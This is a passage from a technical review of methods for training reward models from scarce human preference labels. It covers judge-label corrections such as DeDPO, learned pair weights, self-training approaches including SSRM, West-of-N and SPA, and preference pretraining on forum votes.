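If the judge and the humans disagree on 25% of the pairs, the standard error is about 0.025. The 400 human labels alone would give 0.024, so the 10,000 judge labels add nothing. If they disagree on only 10%, the standard error falls to 0.016, about what 940 human labels would give without a judge.

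A judge that matches people 68% of the time would push the standard error up to 0.028, which is worse than ignoring it. The remedy is to give the judge's part of the estimate a weight λ:

human average on the 400 + λ (judge average on all 10,000 − judge average on the 400).

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value is close to the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. At 25% disagreement it is about 0.48, which lowers the standard error to 0.022, so the 400 labels give about the same precision as 500 would without the judge. At 32% disagreement, the gain is equivalent to fewer than 40 extra labels.

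The same correction works for training. Let ℓ(human) and ℓ(judge) be a pair's loss under the human label and under the judge's label, with N pairs in total and n of them labelled by people. The corrected loss is

(1/N) Σ ℓ(judge) over all pairs + (1/n) Σ [ ℓ(human) − ℓ(judge) ] over the human-labelled pairs.

On average, the two judge terms cancel, leaving the loss that human labels on every pair would have given. The judge must not have seen the human labels for the pairs in the second sum. If the developer also uses those pairs as examples in the judge's prompt, they have to leave each pair out of the examples when the judge labels it. Otherwise the judge can copy the answer, and the measured error will be too small.

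### DeDPO: a corrected loss for direct preference optimization

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied this corrected loss to DPO for models that generate images. The method is easiest to understand as a change to the labels. Write 1 if the first image is preferred and 0 if the second is. A pair without a human label keeps the judge's label j. A pair with a human label h gets the target

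j + (N/n)(h − j).

If the human and judge labels match, the target is that label. If they differ, the correction is multiplied by N/n, because each human-labelled pair represents many others with similar errors. In the main experiments, a quarter of the pairs had human labels, so N/n was 4. When the judge's label was 0 and the human's was 1, the target was 4.

When the target is above 1, training keeps pushing the margin up, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is σ(margin) minus the target, and σ never exceeds 1. A flexible enough model can therefore lower its loss without limit by memorising the pairs on which the judge was wrong. With 400 human labels among 10,000 pairs, the target would be 25 instead of 4, which makes early stopping more important. The loss is correct on average, but it can be very noisy when human labels are scarce.

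Pham and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model's squared error is at most on the order of 1/N plus the fourth power of the judge's error. A judge that improves slowly as data accumulate is therefore good enough. But an off-the-shelf judge with a fixed bias doesn't improve, so its error term stays in the bound however many pairs it labels.

#### Results with a quarter of the human labels

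The experiments used 5,000 pairs, 1,250 of them with human labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, labelled the rest. The table shows scores from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. SD1.5 and SDXL are image generators, and the pairs came from the FiFA and HPDv2 datasets.

| Training labels | FiFA, SD1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
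|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| DPO, 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| DPO, 1,250 human + 3,750 judge | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human + 3,750 judge | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

On FiFA, DeDPO did about as well as DPO with four times as many human labels, while simply mixing human and judge labels brought little or no benefit. HPDv2 is a weaker test because training on 5,000 human labels gave hardly better scores than training on 1,250.

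CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image fits a caption, matched human preferences only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Qwen matched them just over 80% of the time. With SDXL on FiFA, DeDPO scored 22.57 with CLIP as the judge, exactly what the 1,250 human labels achieved alone, and 22.83 with Qwen. This is what the theory predicts. With SD1.5, however, DeDPO scored 21.90 with CLIP, compared with 21.76 from human labels alone. Labels no better than chance shouldn't help, so differences of this size may be partly noise or may come from some other effect of the altered loss.

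Pham and colleagues also held the number of human labels at about 1,200 and increased the number of judge-labelled pairs. Ordinary DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 such pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The correction kept the extra judge labels from harming the policy, but the policy gained almost nothing from them, probably because the small number of human labels limited the correction's precision.

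Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, compared the final images. On 200 prompts, it chose DeDPO's images over those from DPO with 5,000 human labels by about 57% to 30%, and the rest were ties. PickScore showed almost no difference between the two methods for the same generator, so Gemini's clear preference may reflect biases it shares with Qwen. The loss can also be used for text, but these experiments don't show how well it works there.

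### Learning how much each pair should count

The correction in DeDPO treats the judge's errors as an average over the whole dataset. Driss and colleagues instead learn a separate weight for every training pair, using a small set of trusted human labels, the target set. They look for weights w that minimise

L_target(θ(w)),

where θ(w) is the reward model obtained by training on the weighted loss Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ, and L_target is its loss on the target set. All weights start at 1. After training the reward model for a while, the algorithm calculates how a slightly higher weight on each pair would have changed the target loss. It lowers the weights of pairs that would have raised that loss, raises the others and carries on.

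Learned weights changed the result of the same experiment with 45,000 human and 110,000 judge labels. The mixture now gave the lowest loss, and the loss from judge labels alone was much closer to that from human labels alone. Tuning the weights used 3,000 additional human comparisons, so this method doesn't suit someone who has only a few hundred.

Weights also help when the training data come from the wrong domain. A reward model trained on all 155,577 Arena comparisons had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding pairs, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. Driss and colleagues also tried different ways of dividing a fixed number of science and coding pairs between training and tuning. For every total they tried, test loss was lowest when they used 250 pairs to tune the weights and trained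 on the rest. The smallest total was about 1,700 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether 250 would be enough on their own.

Learning one weight per pair can overfit. With 155,577 weights and 3,000 target pairs, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones improved only the target loss. A simpler version uses 4,609 parameters to calculate each weight from the embeddings of the prompt and the two responses. It gave similar results and can assign weights to new pairs. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

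Weights are never negative, so they can reduce the effect of a wrong label but not reverse it. If a judge picks the longer answer in every close pair, lower weights on those pairs make the reward model less biased toward length, but it still doesn't learn which answers people would have chosen. Human labels on some of those pairs would provide that information.

### Choosing which pairs people should label

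A developer can send each pair either to a person or to the judge. Liu and colleagues found that people without language-model tools had higher agreement rates than unaided judge models, by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. If those rates hold elsewhere, 2,000 human labels would fix about 120 verdicts if all the pairs were objective, or about 260 if all were subjective.

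Liu and colleagues nevertheless prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pairs that an annotator couldn't decide. Many subjective pairs were so ambiguous that a human label would have meant little. The best pairs for humans to label are therefore those on which people would mostly agree with each other but not with the judge. Finding them requires some pilot labels, because the judge's uncertainty doesn't reveal its confident mistakes.

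Routing also interferes with the correction, which assumes a random sample. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are hard, with the judge and people disagreeing on 40% of them, while they disagree on 5% of the other 8,000. For the corrected estimate, the best chance of checking a pair is proportional to

√(disagreement rate / cost of a human label).

If all labels cost the same, hard pairs should be checked about 2.8 times as often as easy ones. Of 400 checks, 166 would go to hard pairs and 234 to easy ones. This is as precise as about 515 random checks, provided that each checked hard pair is given a weight of 12 and each easy one a weight of 34, to match the number of pairs it represents. Without these weights, hard pairs would count too much. For example, if the judge overstates A's share by 20 points on hard pairs and 2 on easy ones, the true average error is 5.6 points, but the unweighted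 average over the 400 checks would be 9.5. If people checked no easy pairs, the judge's errors on them would go unmeasured.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, extend this reasoning to two kinds of human label. Two models each offer a free guess at some quantity, such as how polite a message is. A person can say which guess is closer, at a cost of 1, or provide the true value, at a higher cost ρ. Let α₁ be the probability of buying the true value for a given item and α₂ that of buying only the comparison. The method, called PCAL, uses an initial labelled sample to choose these probabilities for each item. It minimises the variance of the final estimate, subject to

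average of (ρ α₁ + α₂) ≤ budget per item.

Dong and colleagues prove that some true values are necessary, because without them the estimate can converge to the wrong answer no matter how much data there is. Comparisons are also worth buying if they provide enough information for their price. In a test that measured how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, PCAL gave more precise estimates than simpler ways of spending the same budget. It estimates a single statistical relationship and doesn't train a reward model, so its value for preference data is still untested.

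The same trade-off arises between quick and careful human comparisons. In Skywork's project, a human label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Quick labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points and fully checked ones by 3.2. If quick labels cost $0.10 and checked ones $0.70, the checked labels brought eight times the improvement for seven times the price, so a developer would have little reason to prefer the quick ones.

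Liu and colleagues also offer a sample budget of $50,000, at assumed prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a judge label guided by human examples and $0.01 for an automatic check. They suggest spending half on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 judge labels and several million automatic checks. But the judge labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for the checks. Three million checks would cost another $30,000, more than the plan spends on either kind of label. The budget could instead cover 50,000 human labels, 300,000 judge labels and one million checks.

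## Letting the reward model label its own new data

A judge model has its own biases, and there may be no good judge for a rare language or a narrow speciality. A developer can instead fit a reward model to the few human labels and use it to label more pairs. This technique, called self-training, dates from the 1960s and works well in image recognition and machine translation. It isn't obvious why it should help here, since the new labels come from a model fitted only to the old ones.

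### The basic loop

1. Fit a reward model to the human-labelled pairs.
2. Score both responses in each new pair and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen. This mark is the pseudo-label.
3. Keep some of these pairs, usually those with the widest margins.
4. Fit a new reward model to the human labels and the kept pseudo-labels together, and repeat.

The pseudo-labels contain no information that the model didn't already have. If a soft pseudo-label equals the model's own probability, the loss on that pair is already at its minimum, so the weights don't change. Hard labels do change the weights, but not always in a useful way. In the earlier toy case, the reward model gave correctness and length a weight of about 0.52 each. If the two features vary independently in the new pairs, refitting on hard labels raises both weights by the same factor, so the model ranks every pair as before but with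 more confidence.

### Where new information can come from

The unlabelled text shows which features occur together. Suppose a medical reward model has learned to prefer the answer with the correct dose. In 80% of the new pairs it labels confidently, only the preferred answer mentions side effects, and in the other 20% only the rejected answer does. Early in training on these pairs, a fresh model's weight on side effects grows 60% as fast as its weight on the dose (0.8 − 0.2). The model can then use side effects to rank two answers that give no dose. Because the dose predicts every pseudo-label, it dominates the model's scores if training runs too long, so the benefit depends on stopping early or penalising large weights.

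The fresh model can learn a false cue in the same way. If the longer answer wins in 80% of the confident pseudo-labels, the model learns to favor length as quickly as it learns a valid cue, and nothing in the pseudo-labels distinguishes the two cues.

New responses, especially those from the policy, can also help by making the reward model's training data more like the responses it will later score. It also helps to generate many pairs and keep only those that the model probably labels correctly. Finally, the labelling model may be more accurate than the final reward model. For example, a pairwise model that reads both responses together can label data for a reward model that has to score each response alone.

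### How a confident error spreads

Suppose the toy reward model compares two responses, one of which is one unit more correct and the other three units longer. It scores the longer response 1.05 higher, which gives that response a 74% probability of being preferred. A developer who keeps only pseudo-labels above 80% would exclude this pair. But if refitting on other pairs doubles both weights, the probability rises to 89%, and the pair enters the training data with the wrong label, even though the model has received no new evidence about length. A confidence filter can only delay this kind of confirmation bias.

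### SSRM: three rounds of self-training

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop, which it calls SSRM, on reward models for language. Its main reward models are pairwise. In each round, SSRM labels the whole unlabelled pool, keeps the pairs with a probability of at least 0.8 (a margin of 1.39), and trains again on those and the originally labelled pairs. In the experiments, every round restarts from the original language model because repeated passes over the same data tend to cause overfitting.

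He et al. took about 700,000 pairs from eight public preference datasets and hid most of the labels. The table shows Llama3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. In the hard chat category, the wrong answers are deceptively attractive.

| Training | Labelled pairs | Pseudo-labelled pairs | Hard chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| One sixteenth of the labels | 43,750 | 0 | 40.8 | 68.8 |
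| Self-training, round 1 | 43,750 | 51,400 | 52.9 | 79.0 |
| Self-training, round 2 | 43,750 | 247,000 | 64.0 | 82.8 |
| Self-training, round 3 | 43,750 | 308,000 | 59.2 | 84.2 |
| One quarter of the labels | 175,000 | 0 | 59.2 | 83.7 |
| All labels | 700,000 | 0 | 65.4 | 86.2 |

Self-training with one sixteenth of the labels closed most of the gap to the model trained on all the labels. Training on a quarter of the labels without self-training came almost as close, so self-training reduced the number of labels needed about fourfold rather than sixteenfold. One sixteenth of this dataset is still about 44,000 labels, a hundred times what many developers have. He et al. warn that when labels are scarce, the first model may learn too little, and its errors could then spread through later rounds.

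Smaller models did less well on the hard chat pairs. Gemma-2B fell from 50.0% to 36.0% when He and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the labels, and three rounds of self-training left it at 35.7%. Even with all the labels it reached only 37.5%, so self-training neither caused the fall nor repaired it. The effect of self-training is clearer for PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, because it was given no new labels. Its accuracy on hard chat fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, while its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%. He and colleagues attribute Gemma's fall to length. The preferred answer tends to be the longer one in ordinary chat pairs and the shorter one in hard pairs, and a small model struggles to fit both. If PairRM already favoured long answers, its pseudo-labels would have strengthened that bias.

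A fixed threshold makes sense only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Gemma-2B was underconfident after the supervised stage, so its labels for pairs above 0.8 were correct more often than its confidence implied. Its calibration improved over the three rounds. He et al. could check this because they had the hidden labels, but a developer with 300 labels would have to set some aside to check calibration.

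### West-of-N: keeping the best and the worst

SSRM takes its pairs as they come and discards the doubtful ones. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, instead create pairs that the model can label easily:

1. Train a base model on the labelled pairs.
2. For each new prompt, sample N responses from the policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst of them.
4. Add these two as a preference pair, with the best as the chosen response.
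5. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of labelled and added pairs.

The name combines "worst" and "best". When the base model is pairwise, Pace and colleagues find the best and worst responses through a knockout tournament. For 64 responses, they first compare 32 random pairs, then compare winners with winners and losers with losers until one of each remains. This takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 2,016.

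A large N makes the labels more accurate because it widens the score gap between the best and worst responses. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, the base model's score has a correlation of 0.7 with it, and the errors are independent across responses. The model then ranks two random responses correctly about 75% of the time. The highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 responses differ by about 4.7 standard deviations in score and, on average, 3.3 standard deviations in quality, so the label is right more than 99% of the time.

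The same selection also magnifies the base model's bias. If the rest of its score is a preference for length unrelated to quality, the best response is on average about 3.4 standard deviations longer than the worst. Length then predicts the winner as well as quality does, so a new reward model trained on these pairs will learn both. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal this, because nearly all of them are right.

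#### N = 2 did harm and N = 64 helped

The main test used an 11-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family, with half of TL;DR's human comparisons (about 32,000) as the labelled data. The table shows, in percentages, accuracy on held-out human comparisons, accuracy on those with confident human labels, and how often the reward model's top choice from 64 responses beat a single response from the starting policy. A separate model trained on held-out human comparisons judged which of these two responses was better.

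| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy, confident labels | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| + self-labelled pairs, N = 2 | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| + best against a random response | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| + best against worst, N = 64 | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

With N = 2, West-of-N is ordinary self-training without a filter, and it slightly lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Pairing the best response with a random one lowered accuracy further but raised the policy's win rate. The two measures can move in opposite directions because accuracy is measured on other models' summaries and the win rate on the policy's own.

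Pace and colleagues also compared West-of-N with adding the other half of the human labels, and West-of-N gave similar or larger gains. This doesn't mean that a pseudo-label is as useful as a human one, because the extra human labels were for responses from other sources, while the West-of-N pairs came from the policy. A fairer test would have had people label pairs from the policy too.

The gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, for example, it matched only 66.9% of human judgments. A developer with 200 labels would probably start from an even less accurate model.

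Two filters improved results further. One drops the pairs in which the base model is least confident, and the other drops pairs whose responses are improbable under the policy. The second improved accuracy less than the first but led to better best-of-N selections. Pace and colleagues chose both cut-offs by validation performance, so the filters also require held-out labels.

In an iterated version, they fine-tuned the policy by reinforcement learning, sampled new responses from it and used the latest reward model as the base for the next round. Human-labelled pairs made up half of the data in every round. The gain in accuracy on human comparisons shrank with each round, but the best-of-N selections improved. Better coverage of the new policy's responses would produce this pattern, but so could a slow drift towards biases that the reward model shares with the automatic judge.

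#### The 1 − 2ε bound

Pace and colleagues prove that West-of-N labels are reliable if the base model is. Suppose the base model's estimate of the true probability that one response beats another is never off by more than ε. Then, as N grows without limit, the selected pair is labelled correctly with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is 90% for ε = 0.05.

The proof starts from the pair with the highest true probability, p_max. The base model gives it at least p_max − ε. The pair that the model selects has at least as high an estimate, and its true probability can be lower than the estimate by another ε. The selected pair is therefore right with probability at least

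p_max − 2ε.

The last step sets p_max to 1, which assumes that people would prefer some response over another with certainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite margin makes a preference certain. If the widest true margin for a prompt is 3, p_max is 0.953 and the bound falls to 85%.

The condition on ε is harder to meet because it applies to every possible pair, not to the average, so one confident mistake is enough to violate it. If people prefer a response 90% of the time and the model predicts 20%, ε is at least 0.7 and the bound is below zero. A large N also makes such mistakes more likely to be selected, since a response with a badly inflated score is likely to rank first. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this over-optimization up to N = 64.

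### How large should N be?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs when the choice of best and worst is always right. Let F be the share of the policy's responses that are worse than y. If the best and worst come from separate samples of N, and no single response is very probable, their result simplifies to

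r(x, y) = (N − 1) · log[ F / (1 − F) ] + a constant for the prompt.

The learned reward ranks responses correctly, but its margins depend on N and the policy, not on how strongly people prefer one response to another. The margin between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 2.2 for N = 2 and 33 for N = 16, even if people would barely notice the difference between the two responses. The formula is only approximate when the best and worst responses come from the same sample, as in West-of-N, but it becomes more accurate as N grows.

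Wide margins make the order easier to learn from few pairs. But a large N removes comparisons between middling responses, so the training data connect less well to the pairs the reward model will later judge. In a synthetic test, larger N did better with few pairs, but N = 2 was at least as good from about 8,000 pairs on. With 131,072 pairs, it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a strong reward model choosing the best response, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and small N never overtook large N.

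Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are easy to get. For human labels, whether this advice works depends on how people find the best response. They count this as log₂ N comparisons, but a knockout tournament among 16 responses takes four rounds and 15 comparisons. Producing 2,048 pairs this way would take 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed to produce 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The advice works if a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as with images.

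The analysis would recommend a small N for pseudo-labels because they cost almost nothing, yet Pace and colleagues found that N = 2 did harm. The analysis assumes that every label is right, but a model labelling its own data is more likely to mislabel close pairs, and it needs a large N mainly to avoid them.

### Why close pairs should go to people

MARS concentrates its paraphrases on close pairs because they carry the most information, whereas self-training discards them. The two policies are consistent because a close pair's value comes from its human label, and in self-training the reward model supplies the label instead.

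Without a filter, hard pseudo-labels have the strongest effect where they are least reliable. Each training pair pushes the margin by the label (1 or 0) minus the model's current probability. Suppose the model gives response A 49% and people would choose it 80% of the time. A human label pushes the margin towards A by 0.31 on average, which corrects the model. A hard pseudo-label goes to B, because the model gives B 51%, and pushes the margin towards B by 0.49. If the model gives a response 95%, its pseudo-label is probably right but pushes the margin by only 0.05.

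This also explains a difference between two experiments. Pace and colleagues improved West-of-N by dropping low-confidence pairs, but Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering human-labelled pairs by confidence made their reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that filtering left the human dataset too small, and that a human label on a close pair still gives information about what people want.

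Not every close pair deserves a human label, since many are toss-ups on which people disagree too.

### SPA: a policy that labels its own responses

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward, so it can label pairs without a separate reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use this in a method called SPA:

1. Train the policy with DPO on a small set of labelled pairs.
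2. For each new prompt, sample two responses from the policy.
3. Mark as chosen the response with the higher value of β log[ π(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ], where π_init is the policy before any preference training.
4. Run DPO on these pairs, and repeat with new prompts.

A response may have a high probability only because it is fluent or ordinary, so dividing by π_init isolates what preference training has changed. In a test of one round, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15.1% with π_init as the reference, 13.7% with the previous round's policy, and 12.8% with no reference.

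SPA keeps every pair but lowers the target from 1 to 0.9 for the 10% with the lowest confidence. To find these pairs, Kim and colleagues exaggerate the difference between the current policy and its reference to imitate a policy with more preference training. In the main experiment, lowering the targets raised the win rate only from 14.4% to 15.4%.

That experiment started from Mistral-7B and 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback, and used about 58,000 further prompts over three rounds. DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone reached a length-corrected win rate of 9.0%. With about 500 labels, two rounds of SPA raised this win rate from 7.9% to 10.4%. The labels come from GPT-4, so they are probably more consistent than human labels would be.

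The uncorrected win rates suggest that some of the gain came from longer responses. In the main experiment, the uncorrected rate rose from 7.7% to 21.1%, much more than the corrected one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 25.4% to 34.8%, while the corrected rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%. On Mistral, Kim and colleagues report that the corrected rate fell from 16.2% after two rounds to 15.4% after three, while the uncorrected rate kept rising. The drop is small enough to be noise, but a model reinforcing its own length bias would produce the same pattern.

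*Self-rewarding* methods also have the policy label its own responses, but they prompt it to act as a judge. When Kim and colleagues replaced SPA's labels with these judgments, the corrected win rate was 9.3%, hardly better than with no new data. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which is a poor judge, so a current model might do much better. In *self-evolved* methods, a reward model learns from its own labels, much as in SSRM. These methods gained far less than LENS in the comparison that started from 1,000 pairs.

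### SSPO: labelling single responses

Many developers who lack comparisons have ordinary question-and-answer data. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, add these unpaired responses to DPO-style training. Their method, SSPO, scores each response by its average log-probability per token under the policy, multiplied by a constant. It then looks for the threshold δ that best separates the chosen from the rejected responses in the labelled pairs. SSPO treats unpaired responses that score above δ as chosen and the rest as rejected, and training pushes the two groups further apart.

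The labelled pairs get most of the weight at first, and their weight then decays towards their share of the data. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses, that share is under 3%. Lee and colleagues argue that emphasising real labels early and updating δ throughout training both guard against confirmation bias. They show that the scores of chosen and rejected responses move apart during training. If those responses come from the labelled pairs, this is weak evidence, because a policy can separate the pairs it trains on without being able to classify new ones.

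A theorem guarantees that some threshold separates all winners from all losers with high probability, but only if their average scores are far enough apart. For 611 pairs and a 95% guarantee, the gap would have to be about nine standard deviations. Using one threshold for all prompts is also questionable, because preference pairs only determine a response's score relative to other responses to the same prompt. An unusual question could lower the probability of every answer, and SSPO would then label good answers to it as losers.

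SSPO's results are nevertheless strong on one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. With 1% of UltraFeedback's labels, it achieved a length-corrected win rate of 26.7%, against 18.2% for SPA and 17.0% for DPO. On Llama3-8B with the same labels, it scored 14.8%, no better than SSRM at 14.9%, but with 10% of the labels it clearly beat every other method compared.

Some of the gain may come from imitation. The single responses came from UltraChat, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning, and in one example from Lee and colleagues, an answer about sewing on a button copies the layout of a similar UltraChat answer. Fine-tuning on the same responses without pseudo-labels would show how much the labels added.

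A toy experiment raises a similar doubt. GPT-2 had to learn from a few pairs that the preferred response was the shortest word in a list. When Lee and colleagues swapped half of the labels, which leaves no information about the preference, SSPO was still 75.7% accurate with 10 pairs, but only 56.3% with 100. Lee and colleagues interpret this as robustness to noise, but the labels were useless, so the accuracy must come from something else, perhaps GPT-2's tendency to assign higher probability to short, common words.

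### GFRIEND: many judgments about one human label

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it names the better response. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trains the model on these written judgments, but still uses human labels to determine which are correct. The method first fine-tunes the model to reason step by step, then has it judge each labelled pair several times, with varied prompts and random sampling. Judgments that agree with the human label are accepted and the rest are rejected. Every accepted judgment is paired with every rejected one, so two correct and three incorrect judgments give six pairs. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, with more weight on pairs of judgments that it generated with high confidence.

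The model supplies the reasoning, but a person has already decided which conclusion is right, so the new pairs are not pseudo-labelled. If the model judges a pair correctly with probability q, five judgments yield 20 · q(1 − q) training pairs on average. That is 5 at q = 0.5 and 1.8 at q = 0.9, so close pairs contribute most. The same factor, q(1 − q), appears in the Fisher information. If the human label on a close pair is wrong, the error is repeated in all of its training pairs, which then favour reasoning that reached the wrong answer.

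Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3,000 labelled pairs, GFRIEND scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 61.2% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same number of pairs. On a medical dataset, also with 3,000 pairs, GFRIEND scored 83.0% and the Bradley-Terry model 68.0%. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 80.1% on RewardBench and 81.0% on the medical dataset.

The size of the advantage is doubtful. The Bradley-Terry model scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other test sets, which is worse than guessing and suggests poor training. The ablation results are also odd, because removing either the repeated judgments or the confidence weights lowered accuracy from 83.9% to below 68%, less than the Bradley-Terry model achieved in the same test. Changing how much each pair counts would not normally change accuracy by 18 points.

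## Pretraining on large public preference data

A developer with 500 labelled pairs can first train the reward model on millions of comparisons that people have already made for other reasons, such as votes on forum answers. The voters judged different questions and had different tastes from the target raters, but both groups probably agree on much of what makes an answer good. The developer then needs the 500 pairs only for what the model hasn't already learned from the votes.

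### The three stages

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this approach to language models as preference model pretraining. It adds a middle stage to the usual two:

1. Train a language model to predict text.
2. Train it as a reward model on millions of public pairs.
3. Continue training on the few target pairs with the same loss.

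The second stage used a tenth of the first stage's learning rate, and the third stage used a hundredth. Small steps at the end help preserve what the model learned earlier. Anthropic later used the same setup for its reward models on HH-RLHF.

The middle stage needs a second term in its loss, which trains the model to keep predicting the text of the better response. Askell and colleagues tested this with Reddit data. With the preference loss alone, the middle stage helped when there were few target labels, but with more labels the model did worse than one that had skipped the stage. Text prediction alone made little difference, and combining the two losses worked best. Askell and colleagues suspect that the model learns shallow features, such as length and word frequency, when trained on the preference loss alone. Yang, Ding and colleagues later found that training the model to keep generating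 text also helped with 8,000 pairs.

### Turning votes and reverted edits into pairs

Askell and colleagues built pairs from three public sources:

- **Stack Exchange (5.8 million pairs).** Each answer's score is log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted it. Two answers to one question form a pair if their scores differ.
- **Reddit (1.1 million).** The two texts are comment threads that differ only in the last comment, and the comment with more upvotes wins. The data come from a hand-picked list of forums.
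- **Wikipedia (1.4 million).** When an editor reverts suspected vandalism, the restored section is the chosen text and the vandalised one is rejected.

Votes also depend on how many people see an answer. Suppose 100 readers see an early answer and 10% of them upvote it, while only 40 see a later, better answer and 15% upvote it. The early answer gets 10 votes and the later one gets 6. The Stack Exchange rule above gives both a score of 3 and skips the pair. *WorldPM*, a larger project by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares upvotes minus downvotes directly, so it would label the early answer as better.

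Readers also vote for jokes and for opinions they share. Longer Stack Exchange answers get slightly more votes, perhaps because their authors put in more effort, but a reward model trained on these votes can learn to favor length itself. Pairs built from reverted edits avoid the popularity problem, but most vandalism is so obvious that a model probably learns little from them about choosing between two competent answers.

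The choice of forum greatly affects the accuracy of the preference model. The Qwen team trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RMB, a test with preferences labelled mainly by GPT-4, accuracy was 76.7% for the Stack Exchange model, 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site gave 75.0%, so the subject seems to matter less than how a community votes.

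The Qwen team also tried dropping every pair that an existing reward model ranked differently from the votes. This raised accuracy on RMB to 76.1% for Quora data but barely changed the result for Stack Exchange data. Part of the Quora gain may come from the existing reward model's own preferences, since the filter keeps only pairs where its ranking matches the votes. The size of the vote gap mattered less. Pairs separated by one or two votes gave lower accuracy on RewardBench than pairs with wider gaps, but higher accuracy on another benchmark.

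### Gains from 500 pairs, and why good-or-bad labels transferred better

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on TL;DR, HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a description) and five datasets of moral judgments. With 500 target pairs, the middle stage clearly improved average accuracy for models above about one billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but less. Of the seven datasets, only TL;DR contains human comparisons of two whole responses, so the results are weaker evidence for chat preferences than the number of datasets might suggest.

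The form of the public pairs mattered too. Instead of training on "A beats B", Askell and colleagues turned each pair into two comparisons:

- "good" followed by A beats "bad" followed by A
- "bad" followed by B beats "good" followed by B

On average, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points with 500 target pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. The loss now compares two labels for the same text, so it never compares A's score with B's. The model still learns which features make text good or bad, but it doesn't have to place all answers on one scale that fine-tuning may later need to undo.

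Askell and colleagues tested this explanation with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. They pretrained models on versions of the order with more and more symbols swapped, then fine-tuned them on the original order. Models pretrained with more swaps needed more target pairs, and with enough swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Good-or-bad pretraining did about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled order. It is therefore safer when the source and target may disagree, but not the best choice when they match closely.

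Another variant replaced the losing Reddit comment with one written by a language model. These pairs transferred better to HellaSwag than pairs of human comments did, and slightly better to TL;DR. But all the wrong answers in HellaSwag are written by models, so the reward model may have improved partly by learning to recognise machine-written text. Results were mixed on the moral judgments, which contain only human writing.

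### What improved as WorldPM grew

The Qwen team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, with ordinary comparisons and using each pair once. They then measured the loss on 12 test sets.

Models of all three sizes improved steadily at spotting factual errors, off-topic answers and other deceptive flaws. Size mattered more on questions with checkable answers. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7B model improved slightly on one programming test and one instruction-following test, but got worse on some harder ones. The 72B model improved on all six. *WorldPM* therefore suggests that a small reward model cannot learn everything in forum votes, however many pairs it is trained on.

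The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. A single sudden drop is weak evidence for that, since the optimisation could also have caused it.

#### Does style explain the missing trend?

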